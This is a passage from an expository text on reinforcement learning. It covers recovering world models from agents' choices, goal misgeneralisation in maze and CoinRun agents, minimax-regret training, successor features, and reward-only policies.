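The robot switches from right to left at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The match with the true value is partly luck, because any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. With goals of 1,000 pushes, the switch would come at 700, and the range of possible probabilities would be only about 0.001 wide.

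A less capable robot's choices give a less precise answer. If the robot only has to succeed half as often as the best possible robot, it may turn either way at k = 6 and k = 7, because the worse alternative is still more than half as likely as the better one. The switch could then come at 6, 7 or 8.

Ten pushes correspond to a goal of depth 21, because each push and its outcome count as separate links and the first turn adds one more. For a perfect robot, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.145 with ten pushes and 0.0145 with 1,000. Longer goals can also make up for very poor performance. If a robot succeeds at goals of 1,000 pushes only a hundredth as often as the best one, the limit is 0.145, the same as for a perfect robot at goals of ten.

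Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but because these agents were model-based, it does not show that a model-free learner would acquire one.

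### Random choices and hidden situations

The original proof assumes that the agent sees its whole situation and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If the robot chooses at random, the observer looks at which way it turns more often. This requires f to be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin at every question would always succeed at least half as often as the best one, yet the observer would learn nothing about the door from its choices. The guarantee is also looser. With 1,000 pushes and f at 0.2, it allows an error of about 0.022, compared with 0.016 for a robot that does not choose at random.

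The extension to hidden situations is stranger because it holds even if every situation looks the same to the agent. A robot that wandered at random would eventually push the door often enough, and would be as likely to open it a given number of times as a robot that could see. The only choice that matters is the first turn, and to make it the robot has to know which alternative is more likely.

The result depends on stating the goals in terms of what really happens, whether or not the agent can observe it. A robot could achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and everything looked the same, it could do perfectly well without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes also notes that penalising the agent for taking a long time might make the result false.

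Cifuentes showed, too, that much simpler goals are enough. The two alternatives in the door example cover all 1,024 possible sequences of ten outcomes. Instead, the observer could ask the robot to choose between several openings in a row and a single failure:

| Openings in a row | Chance of all opening | Chance of one failure | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.3 | p is above 0.68 |
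| 4 | 0.240 | 0.3 | p is below 0.72 |

Two questions about at most four pushes have narrowed the probability to between 0.68 and 0.72. With goals of this kind, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n in the original guarantee.

### Agents outside the theorem

An agent trained for one fixed task may not need the probabilities. If the robot only ever has to get through the door, it should keep pushing until the door opens, whether a push works nine times in ten or once in ten. Its policy is the same in both cases, so it shows only that pushing sometimes works. The theorem therefore does not show that a pole balancer or a walking robot with a single reward must contain a model, though such an agent might still have learned one, as the Sokoban agent seems to have partly done.

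An agent that cares only about the next outcome doesn't need a model either. Suppose a hard push opens the door more often than a soft one. To have the door open at the next step, the robot should push hard, whether the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent with only immediate goals always chooses optimally, its choices need not limit what an individual probability could be.

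A capable agent can also fail to learn about rare events. Suppose a push breaks the handle once in a thousand attempts. Over 100 pushes, the most likely number of breakages is zero, so an agent that knows the risk makes the same choices in the observer's test as one that believes the handle can't break. For a real robot, the chance of breakage might be the probability that matters most.

### Whether the agent uses what an observer can recover

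Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. For example, in the door test with ten pushes, someone could write a table of the correct first turn for each value of k from 0 to 10. A robot that looked up its answers in this table would choose perfectly, and an observer could estimate the probability from its choices, even though the robot would never calculate anything with that probability.

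Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a stricter definition that looks at the inside of a network. They would not say that a table of moves and resulting boards has a model of noughts and crosses, however accurate its predictions. In their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function can read some understandable feature of the world from its internal activity. They add conditions that rule out trivial cases:

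- The model is learned if an equally simple function could not read the same feature from the network's input.
- It is emergent if a simple function could not read it from the output either. Otherwise the task itself might have forced the network to represent it.
- It is causal if the network's output depends on it in a predictable way.

The Sokoban agent does well on these tests. Its plans can be decoded much better from its memory than from the board, so they are learned. They are probably also emergent, because the agent outputs only its next move and an estimated value, which leaves out most of the route. The interventions show that the plans are causal. However, Li and colleagues' definition concerns the state of the world rather than plans, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. The predicted box movements fall between a plan and a world state, because they describe what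 will happen on the board if the agent carries out its plan. The evidence for maps in the blind agents fits the definition more directly, and Li and colleagues cite it as an example.

Richens and colleagues' method doesn't meet this definition by itself, because it infers the probability from many separate choices without examining the agent's internals. But it works on an agent whose internal activity is inaccessible, and it avoids the worry that a probe has supplied some of the knowledge it appears to find. It also recovers the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues leave out. To find out whether the robot at the door uses its knowledge, a researcher would have to locate the probability inside its network and change it, say from 0.7 to 0.3. If the robot uses a single stored estimate, its switch should move from 7 to 3, and its choices about other goals that involve the door should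 change to match. A robot that relies on a table would have no such number, and changing one entry would affect only one answer.

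## Maze agents that pursue the wrong object

Every new Sokoban board still had boxes and targets, so these tests could not show whether the agent would keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal. Other researchers have trained agents to reach an object in a maze or a video game, then moved the object or replaced it with two different ones. Many of these agents still navigated as well as before but went to the wrong thing.

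### Losing the skill or losing the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in agents trained with neural networks. It distinguished this failure from a simple loss of skill, such as a robot falling on ice.

They illustrate the difference with a grid where the agent always starts on one square and the goal is always on another. An agent could learn this task in at least three ways, which all earn the same reward as long as the start and goal stay in place.

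| What the agent has learned | If the start moves | If the goal moves |
|---|---|---|
| The route from start to goal | Wanders at random | Walks to the empty square |
| The way to the goal's old square | Reaches the goal | Walks to the empty square |
| The way to the goal | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |

To tell the failures apart, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely it was that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a simple device reacting to whatever lay directly in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that an agent with a goal had produced the path was 99.99 per cent for paths that led efficiently to the empty square and 7 per cent for wandering paths. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so researchers usually rely on watching the agent.

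Langosco and colleagues use "proxy" for a goal that merely correlates with the reward in training. Goal misgeneralisation requires a proxy and training varied enough for the agent's skill to carry over to new places. The proxy also tends to be easier to learn than the real goal, perhaps because it is easier to detect or comes up more often. An agent that walks to the empty square scores badly on the reward that trained it, unlike the A1 robot, whose dive scored well under a misspecified reward.

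### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the only reward is for reaching the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They used PPO, the same policy-gradient method that had trained ANYmal. Then they put the coin in random places the character could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but it generally ran straight past the coin. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin.

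The number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to whether it is pursuing them, because it hits many by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidents by measuring how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

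When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more random levels helped further. In those levels, an agent that ran past the coin lost reward, so training now favoured going for the coin over moving right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

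Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agent's results improved as the region grew, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

### An actor and a critic with different goals

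Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had each learned. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to these values.

To test the actor, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, so an actor guided by that estimate would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

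The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move in a particular direction. Correcting such an agent's value estimates may not repair it, because an actor can learn a wrong goal of its own even when the critic is right.

A proxy can also be a useful step towards the real goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could be used to open a chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

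### Choosing between two objects

Each of these experiments tests an agent with one kind of conflict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave each agent hundreds of such conflicts and tested whether its training history could predict its choices.

The mazes are eight-by-eight grids in which each square has a one-in-five chance of being a wall. The agent sees the whole maze as a colour image and can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. Its total reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it arrives on its tenth step, and −20 if it never arrives and the episode ends after 200 steps.

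The goal object is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object with PPO for three million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another three million steps, each copy on a red or black object. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis.

Every test maze contained two objects. Besides the familiar colours and shapes, the tests included green objects, circles and hollow diamonds, none of which had been a goal in training. This gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes for every pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

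Since training had never rewarded one object over another in the same maze, the choices could have been haphazard. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess players have ratings, and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the function that turned the pole balancer's weights into probabilities. The assumption is quite demanding, because an agent that chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time, has to choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

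Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 per cent of these held-out pairs, so the agents' choices were far from random. This figure leaves out pairs whose two objects the agent chose almost equally often. It is also an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

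### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Brown and Young measured an agent's preference for a feature, such as red or the cross shape, by averaging the scores of all objects that shared it. Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of any shape. The cross was the most influential feature and black was the least. The walls were also black, so that colour did little to distinguish the goal.

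In one exception, an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. The two agents had both trained on red goals, so someone who had watched only their training might have expected them to respond to red in the same way.

Agents trained on one goal and then another kept preferences from the first. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross was drawn to crosses but still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. Across the whole set of agents, those trained twice valued features that belonged only to the first goal much more than similar agents that had never trained on those features.

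The outcome differed when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little need to learn its shape.

Animals show a similar effect, which psychologists call blocking. Once a tone reliably predicts food, an animal learns little about a light that appears with the tone. The food is no longer a surprise, so there is hardly any prediction error to learn from.

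### A model of how goals build up

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, describes an agent by ten numbers, although the agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. The ten numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. When an object of value v is the only object to reach, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v).

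Training raises the value of the goal. The simulated learner also gets a bonus for keeping some randomness in its behaviour, so the value stops rising at a fixed target instead of growing for ever. If training continues until it reaches this target, the numbers change by the rule

w ← w + (T − v) × Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Here w is the list of ten numbers, v is the goal's present value and T is the target. The list φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. S is a table that describes how readily the agent learns to value each feature (its salience) and how much training on one feature affects another. Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in Sᵀφ. This step is a geometric projection, because it moves w to the nearest point where the goal is worth T.

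If all features are equally salient and don't affect one another, the rule becomes very simple. The goal's colour and shape each gain half of whatever is missing from the target. Let the target be 2 and let all values start at 0:

1. The agent trains on a red cross. Its value is 0, so 2 is missing. Red and cross each gain 1.
2. The agent then trains on a red diamond. Red is already worth 1 and diamond 0, so only 1 is missing. Red and diamond each gain 0.5.

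Red is now worth 1.5, cross 1 and diamond 0.5. The cross has kept its value because no cross appeared in the second round. When the agent chooses between a cross and a diamond of the same colour, the colour adds equally to both, so it chooses the cross with probability σ(1 − 0.5), or about 62 per cent, excluding episodes in which it reaches neither. It favours the cross even though it trained most recently on red diamonds and, by the end of that training, reached them as reliably as it had once reached red crosses.

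The same rule gives different results for other training histories:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Chooses a cross over a diamond of the same colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In the last row the goals share no features, so the agent fully learns the second while fully retaining the first, and their order makes no difference. Brown and Young's real agents behaved in much the same way, with strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

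Real features differ in salience. In the fitted model, a cross has a strength of 8.9, a plus or a ring 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, a diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Ignoring the effects of one feature on another, the gain divides in proportion to these strengths. Training on a red cross would then give about 0.67 to red and 1.33 to the cross, while training on a red diamond would give 1.13 to red and 0.87 to the diamond. This fits the difference in how the two agents treated red.

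### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 settings to all 298 agents and compared the model with simpler versions. The table gives the average error of the predicted probabilities, where 0 is perfect.

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for both objects and for reaching neither | 0.368 |
| Model that considers only the last round of training | 0.204 |
| Model that considers both rounds but not their order | 0.153 |
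| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible fit with separate scores for every agent | 0.092 |

The scores in the last row come directly from each agent's own choices, so they are an upper limit rather than a prediction. The full model's score is nearly four-fifths of the way from guessing to that limit. The model also picked the preferred object in 88 per cent of pairs with a clear preference, or 79 per cent excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

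The model did much worse without information about an agent's earlier training, so that training evidently matters. The order of the two rounds matters much less, since leaving it out barely increased the error. Effects like the one in the worked example therefore account for only a small part of the differences between agents. Including the order helped a little more in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one round of training and used it to predict agents with two. The error was 0.185 with the order and 0.202 without it.

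These results all come from one learning algorithm, one type of network and one kind of maze, with at most two rounds of training. The model also assumes that the values of colour and shape add up, so it would not fit an agent that pursued red crosses but neither red diamonds nor blue crosses.

### The same training with another random seed

Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, from a single random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and the mazes it is trained on. They argue that the many related combinations of goals in their experiment serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but it does not show whether a particular agent would develop the same preferences in a second run.

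In an earlier experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Leaving out cases where the red line was in its way, the agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, so colour seemed to outweigh shape. The agent had misgeneralised if the designer wanted it to seek lines, but not if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things, and nothing in training had settled which was right.

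Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents in smaller mazes. They found that when the original program shrank the image for the agent, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so they redrew both objects to be always visible. Most of their first 100 agents, which differed only in random seed, still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference.

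When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent can learn to find the object through either grid. If it relies on the green one, it can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. It can see a green line as well as it sees the gem, and may then choose by shape. The agents' apparent preference for yellow could therefore be partly due to an inability to see red.

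On black backgrounds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared each agent's choice between a green and a red line with its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The first choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second. That supports the explanation but does not rule out others. Chance seemed to determine which grid an agent came to rely on.

Rare seeds can produce unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated as well as the others and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only that agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the training usually produces.

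The 2021 and 2026 experiments used different objects, networks and mazes, which may be enough to explain why the agents preferred colour in 2021 and shape in 2026. Either result could depend on details as small as how the program draws a line.

### Why average reward tolerates rare failures

If a few unusual levels can teach an agent the right goal, one remedy is to find those levels and train on them more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) investigates a way to do this without knowing in advance what the proxy is.

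The argument starts from a weakness of ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. For example, the cheese might be in the corner in 99 of 100 mazes and somewhere else in the other one. The best possible return in each maze is 1. One agent always goes to the corner. Another goes to the cheese a little clumsily and gets a return of 0.98 in every maze.

| Agent | Return with cheese in the corner | Return with cheese elsewhere | Average | Largest regret |
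|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training would favour the agent with the wrong goal. An agent that always reached the cheese would do better, with an average reward of 1, but in practice training stops before agents become perfect. An agent that already averages 0.99 could gain only 0.01 by learning the right goal.

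Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible policy, measured here as the return lost in each level. Minimax-regret training aims to minimise a policy's largest regret across levels. In the example, it favours the agent that goes to the cheese, even if only one maze in a million were the unusual kind.

Training should focus on mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning it scores far below the best possible policy, rather than on mazes where it scores lowest. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy scores 0 and practising there teaches the agent nothing. Regret in that maze is also 0, so regret-based training ignores it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for worst-case return instead of worst-case regret can still produce goal misgeneralisation.

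### What the proofs guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is perfect for the proxy does badly on the real goal on that level. They prove two things, assuming that training comes within a small margin ε of the best achievable result, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

- If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no more than ε, then some policy is good enough to pass as trained on average return and yet pursues the proxy perfectly in the new conditions.
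- If a policy comes within ε of the smallest possible largest regret, its average return is within ε of the best possible in any mixture of the levels.

The result about average return shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends on which goal its network learns more easily.

The agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy could do the best thing in each level and have a regret of 0 everywhere. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. This guarantees that its average regret is at most ε in any mixture of levels, even if the unusual levels become common.

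This guarantee requires that the distinguishing levels be available for training and that the reward be correct in them. If a designer never thought about cheese outside the corner, the reward there may be wrong too. The guarantee also becomes weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters about a level, because there may then be no single policy that is best in every level.

### Searching for levels with high regret

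Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid to test the idea. In each, a mouse can pursue a proxy goal that usually agrees with the real one.

| Maze | Real goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
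| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed mixture. When the share of distinguishing levels was below that in the table, the mouse did well in the usual levels but pursued the proxy in the distinguishing ones. Langosco and colleagues found that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun, so the share needed varies between environments.

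The regret-based methods add a program called an adversary, which chooses the training levels. A simple adversary samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further practice. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it keeps, such as moving a wall. If the mouse goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, so the adversary keeps that level and the mouse trains on it repeatedly.

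Regret-based training usually worked. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method taught the mouse the right goal when distinguishing levels made up only 1 per cent of the underlying mixture, whereas ordinary training needed 10 per cent. ACCEL did best when given the exact regret. It then succeeded in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

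Exact regret can rarely be calculated, however. The researchers could do so because a standard algorithm finds the best route through a small maze. Without such an algorithm, they estimated the best possible return in a level as the highest return the agent had achieved there. Suppose a level has three chests and the mouse has never opened more than one. If it still opens one each time, its estimated regret is 0, even though it is missing two chests. The adversary then discards a level that the mouse still needs to train on.

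This happened in Keys and Chests, where a mouse seldom does well by luck when there are few chests. When ACCEL used estimated regret, it did worse there than both ordinary training and the simple adversary. ACCEL has more freedom to choose levels, which seems to have made the wrong estimates more harmful.

An adversary can only keep a distinguishing level after finding it, so the adversaries used fewer of these levels as they became rarer. Eventually, every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed in at least one kind of maze. The changes ACCEL made in the main tests could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. A version that could also move the cheese was able to prevent goal misgeneralisation even when every level in the original mixture had the cheese in the corner.

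## Agents designed for a changed reward, body or set of senses

Regret-based training changes which levels an agent practises on, but engineers can also change what the agent keeps from its practice. A stored value combines an action's outcomes with the reward for them, so it becomes wrong when either changes. Three other designs keep different information. The first stores how much of each outcome an action will bring, so it still works when the reward changes. The second chooses actions using only its recent rewards and actions, so it still works when its senses change. The third learns a model of what its actions lead to, which should help when the physics changes, but in tests so far the model has usually needed correcting first.

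### Storing amounts instead of values

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features φ, such as the amount of food and the amount of water it brings. A list of weights w gives the current worth of each feature, and the reward is

r = φ · w

The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. For each action, the agent stores the amount of every feature it can expect, with later amounts counted for less:

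ψ = φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + ...

These amounts ψ are the successor features, and the value of an action is ψ · w. The formula for ψ is the same as for the return, but with feature amounts in place of rewards, so the agent can learn ψ from ordinary prediction errors, one for each feature.

Suppose the agent stands at a junction. The left passage leads to food in two steps and the right passage to water in three, and the agent always walks to the end of the passage it enters. With γ at 0.9, the discounted return is 0.9 of food for going left and 0.81 of water for going right.

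| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stored amount of food | 0.9 | 0 |
| Stored amount of water | 0 | 0.81 |
| Value when hungry, weights (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value when thirsty, weights (0, 1) | 0 | 0.81 |
| Value when a little of both, weights (0.5, 0.6) | 0.45 | 0.486 |

A hungry agent goes left. When it has eaten and become thirsty, the weights change to (0, 1) and it goes right without learning anything new. Reward Bases, the account of hungry and thirsty rats, separates the amount of each thing from its worth in the same way. Barreto and colleagues also give the example of a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary.

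### Outcomes that the old policies never reached

The stored amounts depend on what the agent does after its first step. Suppose it has only learned to fetch food, and turns back whenever it is in the right passage. If it steps right, it then goes back through the junction and reaches the food on the fourth step. The stored amounts for going right are 0.729 of food and no water. When the agent becomes thirsty, both directions have a value of 0, so it has no reason to go right, although water is three steps away.

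Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping a separate set of amounts for each policy the agent has learned. For each action, the agent calculates the value under every old policy and keeps the highest. It then chooses the action with the greatest of these values. If it once learned to fetch water as well as food, it now goes right when thirsty.

They proved that an agent which chooses this way does at least as well as the best of its old policies if the stored values are exact. It can do better than all of them by following different policies in different places. If the values may be wrong by up to ε, the agent can fall short of the best old policy by at most 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.01 could leave it up to 0.2 short. The guarantee compares the agent only with its old policies, so the agent may still do badly if none of them was useful for the new reward.

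The new reward may also depend on something that the agent's features do not describe, such as shade. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee is still possible when no weighting of the features reproduces the new reward exactly.

### Finding out what is wanted

An agent can change its weights quickly only if it knows the new ones. An animal's body can signal hunger or thirst, but a robot has to get its weights from somewhere else. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) explain in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* that most systems of this kind calculate the weights from a sample of situations labelled with the new reward. Nobody can prepare such a sample if the reward is a person's reaction or the current price of electricity, so the agent has to try actions and see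 which ones earn reward.

Bagot and colleagues propose using the stored amounts to direct this search. At each step, their method picks a behaviour that has a high expected reward under the current estimate of the weights, or that leads to features whose weights are still uncertain. Even an agent with nothing new to learn about how to act may have a lot to learn about these weights. So far they have tried the method on a simple nine-by-nine grid.

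Successor features have also worked on a real humanoid robot. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy in simulation, without a particular task, for the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. The system learned its own features, and recordings of human movement kept its behaviour lifelike. To set a new task, someone writes a reward formula, and a program applies it to stored situations to compute a list of weights. The robot then acts on those weights without retraining.

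This handles new rewards but not new physics, so the team also varied the robot's mass, friction and balance during training. The resulting policy earned an average return of 222 on reward tasks in the simulator where it had trained, and 207 in a different simulator. A version that trained and ran in fixed physics, with full information about the simulated body, earned 299. Training for varied physics probably explains part of that difference, but the policy for the real robot also had less information.

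### Adding the physics to the stored amounts

Suppose someone now blocks the right passage at the junction. The stored amount of water is still 0.81, so the thirsty agent walks into the barrier. New weights cannot correct this, because 0.81 is the wrong amount whatever water is worth. Barreto and colleagues' method assumes that the physics stays the same, so the agent has to learn the amounts again.

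Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, try to remove that assumption by separating out the physics as well. Their agent stores a table τ with a row for each ingredient of the physics and a column for each feature of the reward. A list p describes how much of each ingredient is present, and the value of an action is

Q = sum over i and j of pᵢ × τᵢⱼ × wⱼ

For example, suppose a straight step eventually brings 0.9 units of food and a sideways slip brings none. An agent that slips one time in five can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 units. If the floor gets wetter and the agent slips half the time, it can calculate the new value, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 units, without walking anywhere.

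The test uses a grid of three rows and four columns with one blocked square. One end square gives a reward of +1, the end square below it gives −1, and every step carries a small penalty. A move goes in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips to one side or the other. The best route depends on p and the size of the step penalty. When slips are likely, a longer route that avoids the −1 is better, but if the step penalty is large enough, the agent should head for the nearest end square, even if it is the −1.

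Nikulski and colleagues trained the agent on four versions of the grid, which combined a p of 0.65 or 0.95 with a step cost of 0.02 or 0.2. They then tested it on 620 combinations of p and step cost, and gave it the true values each time. They compared it with versions of the agent trained on only one kind of variation, and with universal successor features, an earlier method that does not represent the physics. They trained that method on the same four grids.

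| Agent | What varied in training | Average error in values | Squares with the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | Slipperiness and step cost | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | Slipperiness and step cost | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust successor features | Step cost only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust successor features | Slipperiness only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The earlier method was most accurate when p was just under 0.8, close to the average of the two values it was trained on. It seems to have learned a compromise between the two floors, much as the walking robots did under domain randomisation. After the same training, the new method had less than half the earlier method's error, so the improvement came from how the agent stored its experience.

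The agent in the last row had the least accurate value estimates, but its choice of actions was second best among the agents. To choose well, an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly. If two actions are worth 0.5 and 0.4, and it estimates 0.9 and 0.8, it still picks the better one.

Almost all of the 620 test grids had settings between those of the training grids, so the results show that the agent can interpolate, but not that it can cope with a floor more slippery than any it has met. The agent also had the true slipperiness and step cost, which a robot would have to estimate. In a further test, the agent had to estimate them, and it adapted within 50 steps in every new grid the researchers tried, while the earlier method adapted in only some.

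Another weakness of the calculation is that the list p corrects only the first step when the agent uses amounts it learned under different physics. Suppose the agent needs two successful moves in a row on a floor where each succeeds with probability 0.65, but it learned the amounts where that probability was 0.95. It calculates 0.65 × 0.95, or about 0.62, when the true chance is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. Nikulski and colleagues prove a limit on the harm this can do, but the limit is tight only if all the stored policies come from physics similar to the current physics, because any of them might determine the next action.

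### A policy that receives only its own rewards and actions

A policy can fail when its camera images change, even if the task stays the same, as happened with the robot arm that learned at night and failed at sunrise. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, avoid this by giving the policy only its past rewards and the actions that preceded them, without any camera images. The policy therefore needs a reward at every step to act, even after training.

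A series of single numbers can contain enough information to find a target. For example, if the target is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the agent, and the reward depends only on distance, the agent can work out from the reward how far away the target is.

| | Distance squared | What the agent can work out |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25 | The target is 5 metres away, in an unknown direction |
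| After one metre east | 20 | The target was 3 metres east of the start |
| After one metre north | 13 | The target was 4 metres north of the start |

A step of one metre reduces the squared distance by 2x − 1, where x is how far the target lies in the direction of the step, in metres, before the agent moves. The fall from 25 to 20 therefore gives x = 3 for that step, and the fall from 20 to 13 gives x = 4 for the next. An agent that could see the target would not have needed exploratory steps. The reward-only policy has a memory, which lets it learn to make such inferences.

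Byrd and colleagues trained such policies in simulation to move a point to a target, balance a pole on a cart and drive a racing car seen from above. They used PPO and also pushed the policies to imitate an expert that could observe the full situation. This guidance helped a little in the first two tasks and a lot in the third, where leaving the track ends the attempt and stops the rewards. On the three tasks, the policies scored 95, 66 and 70 per cent as much as policies that could observe the full situation.

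The researchers then changed the colours a camera would see, and scores stayed about the same in all three tasks. The design guarantees this, because the colours never reach the policy. The racing policy also drove well when they replaced the flat view from above with a three-dimensional one and kept the car's physics the same. Finally, with no retraining, the racing policy successfully steered a simulated Stretch, a wheeled home robot, along corridors in 3D scans of two real buildings.

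In the buildings, the reward at each step came from the formula

r = e^(−d) × cos θ

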